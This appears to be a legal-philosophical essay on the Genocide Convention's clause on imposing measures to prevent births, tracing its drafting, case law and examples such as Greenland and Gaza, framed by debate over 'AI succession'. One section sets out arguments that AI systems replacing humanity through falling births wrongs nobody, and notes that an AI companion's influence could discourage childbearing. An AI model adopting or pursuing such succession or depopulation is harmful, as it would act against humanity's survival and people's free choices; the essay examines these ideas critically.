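# Prevention of births as genocide, and what it implies for AI succession

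## The Genocide Convention and the idea of humanity ending without killing

The Genocide Convention is a treaty in which states agreed to treat the destruction of certain human groups as a crime under international law. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 9 December 1948, and it entered into force in January 1951. It lists five kinds of act that can amount to genocide, of which killing is the first and preventing births is the fourth. A government that sterilised every woman of a people to bring that people to an end would commit genocide, even if all of its victims lived to old age.

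This rule is relevant to a debate about artificial intelligence in which it has largely been overlooked. Some philosophers and engineers hold that AI systems will or should take over from humanity as the bearers of civilisation, and that this need not be a catastrophe if it happens gently, for instance because people stop having children. The drafters of 1948 had Nazi occupation policy in mind, but they decided that ending a people without killing anyone belongs in the same list as killing.

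### The act, the intent and the courts

In the text that the United Nations publishes, Article II defines genocide as any of five acts that someone commits "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a protected group "as such". The protected groups are national, ethnical, racial and religious ones, and the Convention covers no other kind. The acts are:

- (a) killing members of the group;
- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
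- (c) deliberately inflicting living conditions on the group that are calculated to destroy it physically, wholly or partly;
- (d) "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group";
- (e) forcibly transferring the group's children to another group.

A prosecutor must therefore prove both one of the listed acts and the specific intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part. If an army massacres villagers to get their land, it has killed members of a group, but the massacre is not genocide unless the army also aimed to destroy the group. It may well be a crime against humanity. Crimes against humanity are grave acts, including enforced sterilisation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and they require no intent to destroy a group.

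Under act (d), the measure must aim at preventing births, and the person behind it must also aim at destroying the group. A state could have the first aim without the second, for example if it wants to slow population growth, and much of the litigation over genocide concerns how to prove the second. Lawyers usually read "imposing" to mean that the measure applies to people who have not freely chosen it.

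Two kinds of court apply these rules. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague hears disputes between states, and Article IX of the Convention lets it decide whether a state has broken the treaty. It can declare a state responsible and order reparation, but it cannot imprison anyone. Individuals can be tried in national criminal courts or in international ones, such as the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda and the permanent International Criminal Court. Article IV, as printed in the United Nations' anniversary edition, *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023), extends punishment to rulers, public officials and private individuals. Article III also makes conspiracy, attempt, complicity, and direct and public incitement punishable.

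The two inquiries can reach different results, as they did over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica in Bosnia. The Yugoslavia tribunal found that the execution of about 7,000 Muslim men there was genocide, and it convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Radislav Krstić, for his role. When Bosnia sued Serbia over the same events, the ICJ held in 2007 that Serbia had not itself committed genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it. States can also avoid the ICJ's jurisdiction. Austin, Atkins and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Theoretical Exercise*, a memorandum from a Stanford Law School policy lab, that China ratified the Convention in 1983 with a reservation against Article IX, so another state almost certainly cannot sue it there.

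### Depopulation in occupied Poland

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, coined the word genocide from the Greek for race or tribe and the Latin for killing. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, Lemkin (1944) defined it as "the destruction of a nation or of an ethnic group". The term included killing a whole nation outright, but he mostly meant a slower process, in which a coordinated plan of different actions attacks the foundations of a group's life with the goal of annihilating the group. He sorted the German methods into eight fields, and under "biological" he described "a policy of depopulation".

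In the part of Poland that Germany had annexed, two Poles could not marry without permission from the German governor of the district, who refused it as a matter of principle. The occupiers deported people for forced labour, which kept men and women apart. They also set rations so low that underfed parents had fewer children, and those children were less likely to survive. Meanwhile, German families in Poland with three or more minor children received a subsidy. The occupiers could carry out these measures without shooting anyone, though they relied on an army to make refusal pointless.

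The chapter's footnotes, reproduced on the history site PHDN, cite a report from the Primate of Poznań to Pope Pius XII for the marriage ban. They also quote a passage by Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official, in which Hitler says he would keep the men and women of unwanted peoples separated for years, since there were "comparatively painless, or at any rate bloodless" ways to make a people die out. Historians have since cast serious doubt on Rauschning's account of his talks with Hitler, so the passage is poor evidence of what Hitler said, but Lemkin's use of it suggests what he thought the crime had to include.

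Lemkin gave two reasons for calling such a policy a crime. A destroyed nation can contribute nothing further to the world, and its destruction offends our sense of justice much as a murder does. In *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention*, Schabas (2022), a leading scholar of the Convention, warns against treating Lemkin as a lawgiver. He distinguishes what the states that made the treaty intended from what Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", hoped for. The law depends on how much of Lemkin's idea the delegates adopted.

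### From the 1946 resolution to the first draft

They adopted the peacetime part first. The tribunal that tried the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946 could punish crimes against humanity only if they were connected to the war, so it did not punish what the regime had done to German Jews before 1939. Schabas relates that Henry King, one of the prosecutors, met Lemkin in Nuremberg after the judgment and found him angry about this gap. Lemkin went back to New York and persuaded Cuba, India and Panama to sponsor a resolution in the General Assembly.

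The outcome was Resolution 96(I), *The Crime of Genocide*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 11 December 1946, without a vote according to its catalogue. *The Crime of Genocide* describes genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups", and compares it with homicide, which denies an individual the right to live. It also mentions "great losses to humanity", meaning the contributions such groups would have made, which is Lemkin's first reason almost unchanged. Two years later, Article I of the Convention made genocide a crime "whether committed in time of peace or in time of war".

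The resolution called for a convention, and the UN Secretariat prepared the first text, the *Draft Convention on the Crime of Genocide* (1947). Three experts helped John Humphrey, the official in charge: Lemkin, the Romanian jurist Vespasian Pella, and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, the French judge at Nuremberg. They divided genocide into three forms. Physical genocide destroys a group by killing its members or putting them in conditions that will kill them. Biological genocide stops the group from reproducing. Cultural genocide leaves the people alive and able to have children but erases what marks them out as a group, such as their language. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report on the draft, *Issues draft of genocide resolution to prevent murder of racial religious groups*, explained the biological form as killing a human group "through delayed action".

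Under the biological heading, the draft listed "restricting births" through sterilisation or compulsory abortion, segregation of the sexes, and obstacles to marriage. According to Austin and colleagues, the commentary even included the case of a government that systematically assigns men and women to work in different places. Unlike the eventual treaty, the draft also covered political and linguistic groups, and acts meant to prevent a group's "preservation or development" as well as acts meant to destroy it. Donnedieu de Vabres called it a "maximum programme", from which the General Assembly could take what it liked.

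### Why the prevention of births stayed

Governments began to narrow the draft but kept the restriction of births in it. France thought the draft far too wide and asked for a definition limited to physical and biological genocide, which still covered restricting births as well as killing. It argued that a ban on cultural genocide would invite political interference in the domestic affairs of states. The United States proposed to insert the word "compulsory" before "restrictions of births", an early sign that the delegates had coercion in mind. Norway remarked that only a state could restrict births by obstructing marriage, and used this to argue for international jurisdiction over officials.

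In the spring of 1948 a committee of seven states (China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela) reworked the text, and nearly left out the clause on births for drafting reasons. One proposal defined genocide as the intentional destruction of a group in whole or in part. France and Venezuela objected that a strict reader might take this to exclude biological genocide where part of the group survived, and the committee dropped the proposal. When the committee turned to the list of acts, France worried that a separate item on births would encourage courts to read the list narrowly. The committee meanwhile adopted an item on acts against the "corporal integrity" of members of the group, which would have covered forced sterilisation but hardly a ban on marriage.

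Poland's delegate then observed that "it was possible to destroy a group without destroying its members", and gave the example of prolonged segregation of the sexes. Lebanon proposed a separate item on measures against births. The committee adopted the words "any act or measure calculated to prevent births within the group", which it later changed to "imposing measures". Its commentary describes measures of any kind that are intended "forcibly" to prevent the births by which a group reproduces itself.

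The text then went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, which debated the clause in Paris on 23 October 1948. According to the minutes, the United Nations' *Eighty-second meeting* (1948), only the Soviet Union proposed an amendment, which would have named sterilisation and compulsory abortion in the clause. Its delegate, Platon Morozov, said he objected to the existing wording, not to treating the matter as genocide. Iran's delegate replied that the general wording already covered both methods. The committee rejected the Soviet amendment by 30 votes to 5, with 7 abstentions, and adopted the clause by 30 votes to none, with 3 abstentions.

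Austin and colleagues call the historical evidence conclusive that preventing births can be genocide even without any killing. Their memorandum argues for a thesis, and it grew out of a partner organisation's question about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, but the minutes support them on this point, since the one delegation that attacked the clause accepted its premise. However, the history establishes only that preventing births is the kind of act that can constitute genocide. Genocide also requires specific intent, which the memorandum's study of the drafting deliberately leaves aside, and a birth-control campaign without that intent is not genocide, however brutal.

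### Why children stayed and culture went

Later the same morning, Syria proposed that forcing members of a group to abandon their homes should also count as genocide. The committee rejected the proposal by a wide margin. Cuba's delegate said that genocide was essentially the destruction of a human group. Egypt's delegate said that the acts in the Syrian text created displaced persons but did not destroy groups. Expulsion can be cruel, but the people expelled can still have children.

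Greece then proposed including the forcible transfer of children. The Secretariat's experts had classed this as cultural genocide, a category that already seemed likely to be dropped. Greece had a recent grievance, because tens of thousands of children had been taken out of the country during its civil war, but it argued on other grounds that taking a group's children away could destroy the group as effectively as preventing their birth. The Soviet Union replied that there was no historical example of genocide by this method. Uruguay sided with Greece. The American delegate asked what difference it made to a group whether someone prevented a birth half an hour before it was due or abducted the child half an hour after, and added that a mother would see little difference either. Once it was clear that the clause covered only transfers intended to bring about the group's physical destruction,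 the committee accepted it by 20 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions.

So the clause on births, which nobody had voted against, became the standard for judging a clause that many delegations disliked. Two days later, on 25 October, the committee voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to exclude cultural genocide at the United Nations' *Eighty third meeting* (1948). (A historical note on the UN's legal website, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, places the decision on children after this vote, but the meeting dates suggest the opposite order.) Opponents raised the same objections that France and the United States had raised in 1947. They argued that questions of language and culture belonged with the protection of minorities, and that banning books might be vile but was far less grave than genocide.

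Carstens, in *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates*, describes the result as a minimalist treaty that covers some kinds of physical and biological harm and almost no cultural harm. That seems right, and the line is fairly sharp. A state that forcibly prevents births within a people commits one of the five acts even if it leaves their language alone, whereas wiping out the language while the people go on having children is not one of the five.

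### AI succession, and the thought that nobody is wronged

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the main or only bearers of civilisation. It has serious defenders. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and returned to the subject in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the interview, he argued that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single body speaks for humanity or can make it act together;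 researchers will work out how intelligence functions; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's four steps support a prediction, and someone could accept all of them and still dread the outcome. He separately suggests that we are free to regard such systems as our offspring and take pride in them. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and held a symposium on the theme in San Francisco in June 2025, would welcome only a "worthy successor", a system so capable and so valuable in its own right that we would gladly leave the future of life to it. He opposes a race to build one.

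None of these arguments depends on killing. Shiller's argument requires that living people lose little, which rules out a massacre. The obvious alternative is a last generation that lives well and has no children. This report uses "peaceful succession" to mean AI succession in which no one is killed and humanity ends because too few or no children are born. It might happen through private choices alone, or through AI-driven depopulation, which is a fall in births towards zero caused by AI systems or people using them, whether or not anyone intends it.

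The argument for peaceful succession seems, at first sight, hard to answer. It starts from the premise that a wrong needs a victim. When a killer ends a life, the victim is the person who would otherwise have gone on living. But when a couple decides against having a child, they deprive no child of anything, and we don't think that childless people have wronged anybody. The same reasoning applies if every couple on earth makes that decision. The living have all done as they wished with their own lives, and the people who would have come after them never exist, so they lose nothing. If the machines that remain continue science and music, even the loss to the world seems small. On this view, a humanity that merely stops having children wrongs nobody, and anyone who calls its end a tragedy may be grieving for an abstraction.

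No court has applied the Convention to AI succession. The measures in Article II(d) are imposed, whereas the couples in the argument act by choice, and preventing births may be wrong only because of what it does to the people forced to undergo it. But the drafters had already adopted an item on physical harm to a group's members when Poland and Lebanon asked for another on births, and their arguments for it concerned the destruction of the group. The second item would seem unnecessary if the coerced parents were the only victims when a people ends for lack of children.

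## Which measures count as preventing births, and when they are imposed

The delegates who added that item in 1948 did not define "measure", and they rejected the Soviet list of methods, which left judges to decide what the word covered. Judges have had few occasions to do so. *A Legal Analysis of Genocide by "Imposing Measures Intended to Prevent Births"* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, noted that no one had yet been charged with this genocidal act in an international court. Much of the law on it comes from remarks in judgments about other acts and from the trials of a few Nazi officials. Before the International Court of Justice decided *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), claims under Article II(d) had twice failed for lack of proof. In that case, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the court found that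 Myanmar had imposed measures on the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, that were intended to prevent births.

### The list in the Akayesu judgment

In September 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, who had been mayor of a Rwandan commune during the 1994 genocide. He was the first person an international court found guilty of genocide. The prosecution had not charged him with preventing births, but the judges discussed every act in the definition of genocide. Under the fourth act, imposing measures intended to prevent births, they listed sexual mutilation, sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and bans on marriage. The Case Matrix Network, an online digest of international criminal law, pairs this passage with one from the same tribunal's 1999 judgment against Georges Rutaganda. There the judges repeated the list but made the coercion explicit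 by writing "enforced sterilization" and "forced separation".

Most of the measures on the list were old. The Secretariat's 1947 draft had included separation of the sexes and obstacles to marriage. In 1948 an American military tribunal convicted Ulrich Greifelt, Himmler's deputy in the programme to Germanise occupied territory, partly for "hampering the reproduction of enemy nationals". The method was a series of decrees that curtailed marriages, chiefly among Poles, and Greifelt had signed several of them. Lemkin had described this policy in 1944. In his 1960 commentary on the Convention, Nehemiah Robinson grouped such decrees with sterilisation because they are equally restrictive and produce the same results, so his test depends on how restrictive a measure is, whatever its method.

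Fournet (2023), in *Standing the Test of Time*, argues that the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals treated the Convention as a "living instrument", the European Court of Human Rights' phrase for reading its own treaty in the light of present-day conditions. On Fournet's account, the tribunals brought in acts that the drafters had not contemplated, above all sexual violence, and gave up some legal certainty to modernise the text. That seems right about rape, but it fits the rest of the list less well, because the drafters of the births clause deliberately chose open wording and had marriage bans and the separation of couples in mind.

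The strangest item on the list is forced pregnancy, because it results in a birth. In a society where the father's identity determines the child's group, the judges wrote, a man of another group might rape a woman to make her bear a child who will not belong to her people. Johari (2026), in *Forced Pregnancy and the Perpetrator’s Theory of Descent*, objects that the judges did not need this example to decide the case, so it is not binding. Johari also objects that the example depends entirely on a rule of kinship. Among a people that traces descent through the mother, the same rape with the same purpose would add a member to the group, and the act would fall outside Article II(d) although the woman suffered just as much.

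The Akayesu judgment describes killers in Rwanda who murdered pregnant Hutu women because the fathers were Tutsi and the unborn children therefore counted as Tutsi. The same belief, that children belong to their father's group, might lead other perpetrators to force pregnancies.

Johari adds that later panels at the tribunal dropped the example. That is true of two, but a third, which tried Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana in 1999, agreed with the Akayesu explanation of the clause without objecting to any part of it. The example therefore has slightly more support than Johari allows, though no court has applied it. It may now get more use, because in July 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution that lists forced pregnancy beside forced contraception, abortion and sterilisation, and attaches a phrase about intent to destroy a group to all of them. The example also shows how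 firmly the judges tied the clause to the group, since they count a birth as prevented even when a child is born, if that child belongs to a different group.

### Trauma, threats and the capacity to have children

The Akayesu judges also held that a measure can be mental as well as physical. A rape victim may refuse to have children afterwards, and threats or trauma can lead other members of a group to refuse too. These people can still conceive but decide not to. The judges counted the measure because of what had led to that decision. The argument for peaceful succession relies on couples deciding for themselves, but on the Akayesu reading, a court would also have to ask what led them to their decision.

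The ICJ has been more cautious. In *Sexual and Reproductive Violence as Genocide in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, Vitug (2026) describes the two cases in which the court rejected such claims. In its case against Serbia, Bosnia argued that rape had injured women's reproductive organs and left some infertile, that sexual violence had made men unable to father children, and that husbands might reject women who had been raped, while unmarried victims might not find husbands. The court held in 2007 that Bosnia had not provided enough evidence for any of these arguments. Bosnia also argued that forced impregnation fell under the clause on transferring children. The court rejected this too, because Bosnia had not established either a policy of forced pregnancy or an aim of moving children from one group to another.

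In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the court accepted that rape and sexual violence can fall under Article II(d), but only if they affect the capacity of the group's members to procreate. It would also consider whether the acts were systematic. Croatia's claim failed because it had not shown that the perpetrators acted in order to prevent births.

If "capacity" means bodily capacity, the condition excludes the traumatised woman described in the Akayesu judgment. On that reading, if the condition applied beyond sexual violence, it would also exclude marriage bans, since unmarried people can conceive, which would contradict the drafting history and the Greifelt conviction. It is more plausible to read the condition as a rule about sexual violence, and "capacity" as including the practical ability to found a family. A defendant could still argue for the narrower reading, and anyone accused of discouraging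 births by purely psychological means would do so.

### What a prosecutor need not show

Schabas's *Genocide in International Law* (2000), as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, treats the act as complete once someone has imposed the measures, even if births do not fall. A government that bans marriage within a people has therefore committed the act even if couples go on having children in secret. The perpetrator also does not have to aim to stop births altogether. Pieter Drost, a Dutch jurist who wrote an early study of the Convention, thought in 1959 that partial prevention was enough, and Machteld Boot took the same view in 2002. The International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) adds that the group itself need not be destroyed, since one of the listed acts is sufficient when committed with a clear intention of destroying the group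 wholly or partly.

Schabas also contrasts measures against births with act (c), inflicting destructive living conditions. Those conditions must be calculated to destroy the group physically, while measures against births need only be intended to prevent births. They can therefore play a minor part in a plan that relies mainly on killing. The perpetrator must still have the specific intent to destroy the group, but need not expect the birth measures to destroy it.

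A single victim can be enough, because the *Elements of Crimes*, which guides judges at the International Criminal Court, requires that the perpetrator impose measures on "one or more persons". But the conduct must belong to a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group, or be capable of destroying the group by itself, so an isolated forced abortion would rarely qualify. The prosecutor must also prove that the measure was meant to prevent births within the group. For rape, the Case Matrix Network's commentary explains that intent to abuse the victim sexually is not enough to meet this requirement.

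### The fertility clinic in Gaza

This question of purpose is central to a dispute about Gaza. In December 2023 a shell hit the Al-Basma clinic, the territory's largest fertility centre, and destroyed about 4,000 embryos and 1,000 samples of sperm and unfertilised eggs. In March 2025 a UN Commission of Inquiry on Israel and the occupied Palestinian territory found that Israeli forces had attacked the clinic deliberately, that there was no credible evidence of military use of the building, and that the destruction was a measure intended to prevent births among Palestinians in Gaza. The commission's findings do not bind Israel, which rejected them. Israel's mission to the UN in Geneva called the allegations unfounded and accused the commission of pursuing a political agenda and relying on second-hand, uncorroborated sources.

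The finding extends the clause. Earlier authorities deal with things done to people, such as an operation or a ban, whereas a shell that destroys stored embryos leaves the patients' bodies unchanged. That difference alone should not defeat the claim, because for some patients the embryos were the only realistic chance of a child, so the strike did affect their capacity to procreate. Only a small share of Gaza's births depended on the clinic, but that does not matter if partial prevention is enough.

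The other extension is harder to defend. A sterilisation order or a marriage ban is plainly meant to reduce births, but an army that hits a building during a war may have been aiming at something else or may not have known what was inside. The commission therefore had to infer the purpose from the nature of the target and the lack of a military reason. The case fits the clause fairly well if that inference is sound. Otherwise, the strike was not a measure intended to prevent births, though it may still have been a war crime.

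### Two meanings of "imposing"

Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, stood trial in Jerusalem in 1961 under an Israeli statute that borrowed from the Convention. The fourth count concerned measures to prevent births among Jews. The court took "imposing measures" to mean putting them into effect, or at least ordering others to do so. By that standard, the prosecution had not proved its case about sterilisation.

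For Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp in occupied Bohemia, by contrast, the judges held that the order to carry out abortions and its implementation were fully proved. Karl Rahm, a former commandant, had stated at his own trial that Eichmann directly notified the head of the Jewish administration there of the duty to carry them out. The judges convicted Eichmann of devising measures to prevent childbearing, by forbidding births and having pregnancies terminated in the ghetto, with intent to exterminate the Jewish people. Schabas summarises the judgment as finding that Eichmann's part in "imposing" measures was unproven, but in the passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that finding covers only sterilisation.

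In the Eichmann judgment, the word "imposing" marks the line between a plan and its execution, though an unfinished plan can still lead to a conviction for attempt or conspiracy. The word also concerns consent. The main authority on this point is the International Law Commission, the expert body that prepares codifications of international law for the UN General Assembly. Its 1996 commentary says that "imposing measures" indicates that an element of coercion is necessary, so the clause does not apply to voluntary birth-control programmes that a state sponsors as social policy.

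The commentary is not binding, and the draft code it belongs to never became a treaty. But it agrees with the drafting history, since the delegates had coercion in mind, and no court seems likely to reject it. Its weakness is that it mentions compulsory sterilisation and abortion in a footnote, and voluntary programmes in the text, without explaining how much pressure makes a voluntary programme compulsory.

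### From force to a legal ban and a threat

Every authority from the 1947 draft onwards treats forced sterilisation and forced abortion as measures that prevent births. Disputes about them concern only proof and intent.

A legal ban counts almost as clearly, although the state may never touch anyone. Poles who could not get permission to marry, and women in Theresienstadt who knew that the authorities forbade births, might comply without a guard present. The Greifelt and Eichmann convictions both rest on such orders, and the Rwanda tribunal listed the prohibition of marriages without any further condition. There is less legal authority for counting policies that make births difficult without forbidding them. The commentary to the 1947 draft included work assignments that separate men and women, but the Rutaganda judges later spoke of *forced* separation. It is therefore unclear whether a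 labour policy that merely keeps couples apart for most of the year would still count.

The Akayesu passage covers threats that lead people not to procreate, but like the rest of that list, it is limited because the judges had no such charge before them. The neighbouring clause on transferring children gives some support. It uses the word "forcibly", which the *Elements of Crimes* explains is not limited to physical force and includes threats or coercion, such as that caused by fear of violence, duress, psychological oppression or abuse of power. The births clause has no such explanation, but it would be odd to read coercion more narrowly there, since the delegates of 1948 justified the clause on transferring children by comparing the transfers to preventing births.

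### Concealment, and the Greenland case

A measure can also be imposed without the knowledge of the people concerned, so that their will plays no part. The Nazi leadership considered this. Rudolf Hoess, the commandant of Auschwitz, declared at his trial in Poland that the experiments in mass castration and sterilisation followed Himmler's plans and were meant to destroy the Slav nations biologically in a way that would look from outside like natural extinction.

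The published report of the trial discusses the experiments under the heading of genocide, but they do not quite settle whether a secret measure is "imposed". The prisoners on whom the doctors experimented were under guard, so coercion was never in doubt, and the hidden programme for whole nations remained a plan. A better guide is the rule in the *Elements of Crimes* for enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity, under which consent obtained by deception is not genuine consent. If deceived consent does not count, it is hard to see how a secret measure could be voluntary when nobody consented to it at all. The argument for applying the same reasoning to genocide is strong, although no court has yet made it for Article II(d).

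In Greenland, for example, Danish doctors began fitting intrauterine devices on a large scale in the second half of the 1960s. These small contraceptive coils sit in the womb and work for years. Danish officials wanted to slow Greenland's rapid population growth. By the mid-1970s, according to Danish authorities, as many as 4,500 women and girls had received a coil, about half of those of childbearing age, and the birth rate had dropped steeply.

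The total includes some women who wanted the device and others who did not know what the doctor had done. A joint Danish and Greenlandic inquiry reported in September 2025 that more than 350 women said health staff had given them contraception without their consent or without telling them what it was, and that some had been 12 or younger at the time. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised in Nuuk later that month, and in December 2025 the Danish government agreed to pay each affected woman 300,000 kroner in compensation.

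Few of these women seem to have met with violence. They went to a clinic, or their school sent them there, and a doctor fitted a coil without their consent. Coils can be removed, so most of the cases fall outside the International Criminal Court's definition of enforced sterilisation, which excludes birth control with no permanent effect in practice. But Article II(d) does not require permanence, and the Akayesu list includes forced birth control, so there is a good case that the fittings without consent count as imposed measures intended to prevent births. Múte B. Egede, then Greenland's prime minister, called the campaign genocide in December 2024. Whether it was genocide depends mostly on specific intent.

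### Penalties, payments and persuasion

A severe penalty for having a child, such as imprisonment for a third, amounts to a ban. Johari notes that UN investigators treated limits on the number and spacing of Rohingya children as genocidal acts. China's punishments for unauthorised births in Xinjiang raise the same issue. Other penalties are mild, such as losing a place in a queue for housing or paying slightly higher tax for each child. No court has decided how severe a penalty must be to count as coercion.

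Robinson's test could help decide whether a fine counts as preventing births, though he had harsher measures in mind. A fine that would ruin a family restricts it about as much as a prohibition would. Under this test, the same fine could be coercive for a poor minority and trivial for its rich neighbours, so a court would have to consider the people who faced the fine as well as the text of the law.

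Payments are closer to the voluntary programmes that the International Law Commission excluded. A state that offers money to anyone who accepts a contraceptive implant gives people another option and takes nothing from those who refuse. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats in roughly this way in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, asking whether a proposal makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would normally have been.

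The difficulty is deciding what is normal. Suppose a government takes a people's land and then offers food to those who agree to sterilisation. Those who refuse are no worse off than they were just before the offer, but if the comparison is with their position before the confiscation, the food is part of what the government took, and the offer penalises them for having children. A court should use the earlier starting point, because otherwise a state could make any measure voluntary by impoverishing people first. No court has decided this, though, and a payment to people whose poverty the payer did not cause would probably still fall outside the clause, even if they could hardly afford to refuse it.

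The Commission derived its exclusion from the word "imposing", which describes how a measure reaches people, whatever the motive behind it. The exclusion should therefore cover even a voluntary scheme to make a people disappear. One could object, with some force, that the Commission excluded only programmes of *social policy*, and that such a scheme is not social policy in any ordinary sense. But the Convention deals with motive separately, through specific intent. If destructive intent could turn an offer into an imposed measure, the requirement of coercion would make no difference in the cases where it is most needed.

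There is almost no legal authority on persuasion. The Akayesu judges spoke of people who are led not to procreate, and the means they named were threats and trauma, although the phrase alone might cover a clever advertising campaign. Lies are a harder case. A government that falsely tells one ethnic group that pregnancy will probably kill its women has used fear as well as deceit, so a prosecutor could draw on both the mental measures in Akayesu and the rule about deceived consent. Either would be much harder to apply to a campaign that only exaggerates the pleasures of a childless life. No authority deals with influence that is truthful but very hard to resist, such as an AI companion might have over someone who depends on it.

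The offence of inciting genocide does not fill this gap, because it covers those who publicly urge others to commit genocide, and a speaker who urges people to have no children of their own is not asking them to impose anything on anyone. So if a government persuaded a people by honest means to have no children, hoping the people would disappear, it would have the intent that the Convention condemns but, on the Commission's reading, would not have committed the act in Article II(d).

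## When preventing births aims to destroy a group

A government may also force people to have fewer children without wanting them to disappear as a people. During the state of emergency that Indira Gandhi's government declared in India in 1975, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under threat of losing wages or housing. The victims belonged to a national group, and the officials meant to prevent births within it. But they wanted to slow population growth, and nobody seriously suggests that they were trying to destroy the Indian nation.

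The officials thus had the first of the two intents that genocide requires, but not the second, the specific intent to destroy the group. Ambos (2009), in *What does 'intent to destroy' in genocide mean?*, calls the second an "ulterior intent" because it can go far beyond what the perpetrator manages to do. A racist who sets out to destroy the Black population of a large city but kills only a few people has that intent, even though he could never have carried it out.

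Suppose a state limits families in one minority to two children because their region is short of water. This measure is intended to prevent births within a protected group. If the officials would be content for the minority to stay at its present size, they lack the specific intent to destroy the group that genocide requires, though they may be guilty of a crime against humanity. If they hope the limit will help make the minority vanish, the same decree is part of a genocide.

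### Inferring the aim from the conduct

People who aim to destroy a group rarely put it in writing, so judges may infer the aim from what the perpetrators did. Judges look at the scale of the conduct, the choice of victims, and other wrongs that the perpetrators systematically committed against the same group. The charge fails unless the aim to destroy the group is the only reasonable inference from the evidence.

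The standard of proof is also high. Marko Milanovic notes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the ICJ still requires "fully conclusive" evidence, which he thinks is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, stresses that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but need not be the perpetrator's only intent. An army can aim both to take a people's land and to destroy the people. So when there is another explanation, a court has to check whether the evidence supports it and whether it excludes the aim of destroying the group.

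Intent to destroy a group is harder to prove with birth prevention than with massacres, because slowing population growth is a common and often respectable policy, and a government can nearly always claim that as its aim. It would count against this claim if the state exempted a neighbouring people that was growing just as fast, kept the limit in force after the birth rate had fallen well below the stated target, or took away children born in spite of the limit.

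According to Harvard's *"Intention and Genocide" A New Article by Frances Kamm* (2025), the philosopher Frances Kamm uses a counterfactual test, asking whether someone would still have acted if the act had lacked a certain effect. She applies it to cases in which a state also acts in military self-defence, but it could help with the prevention of births too. The result depends on which effect is chosen. No government would bother with sterilisation if it did not reduce births, but that proves only an intent to prevent births. The more useful question is whether the government would still have acted if it had known that the group would settle at a smaller, stable size. If so, it probably did not need the group to disappear.

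*Reframing Genocide* (2025), a law article, rejects the search for individual intentions. It argues that genocide is a collective process arising from structural conditions, that any finding about one person's intentions is highly speculative, and that this uncertainty makes it easy for states to deny what they are doing. Such denial is especially troubling when a state prevents births, because a programme that will end a people in eighty years may look like family planning for the first twenty. But without some requirement of intent, it is hard to see how the law could distinguish India's sterilisation campaign from an attempt to end a nation.

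### Purpose or knowledge

Most courts have held that officials who know a people will disappear, but do not want it to, lack the intent required for genocide. As Ambos recounts, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held in 2001, in the case of Goran Jelisić, that the perpetrator must *seek* the group's destruction. Another panel held in 2005 that knowing destruction will inevitably or probably follow is not enough. In General Krstić's case, the appeal judges found that he knew of the genocidal intent of others in the Bosnian Serb army but did not share it, so they replaced his conviction for committing genocide with one for aiding and abetting it.

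Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, made the best-known case for the opposite view, starting from the meaning of "intent". Common-law judges traditionally held that people intend whatever they know is practically certain to follow from their acts, and required a further purpose only for certain crimes, such as burglary. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar default: people intend a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This default does not apply where the law provides otherwise, and Greenawalt argued that the delegates of 1948 never settled whether the law does so for genocide.

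He then described two kinds of case that the purpose rule handles badly. In the first, a subordinate knows that he is helping to destroy a people but may have no feelings about it. An example is the head of a death camp who kills whoever arrives because that is his job. In the second, a campaign has a different official goal. Between 1962 and 1972, for example, attackers killed as many as half of the Northern Aché, an indigenous people in Paraguay, to free their land for development. Paraguay's defence minister admitted the attacks but said that there was no genocide because there had been no intent to destroy.

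Greenawalt therefore proposed that someone who commits a genocidal act should be guilty of genocide if they acted to further a campaign that targeted members of a protected group and knew that the campaign's goal or "manifest effect" was to destroy the group, at least in part. He recognised that this test could cover too much because the clause on births is vague, so he added two limits. The perpetrator must know that the campaign very seriously threatens the survival of the group or of a clearly defined segment of it. The act must also be a criminal wrong in its own right, and here he cited the International Law Commission's requirement that birth measures be coercive. According to Greenawalt, the Commission excluded voluntary programmes partly in response to claims in the 1960s that American birth-control programmes were genocidal towards African Americans.

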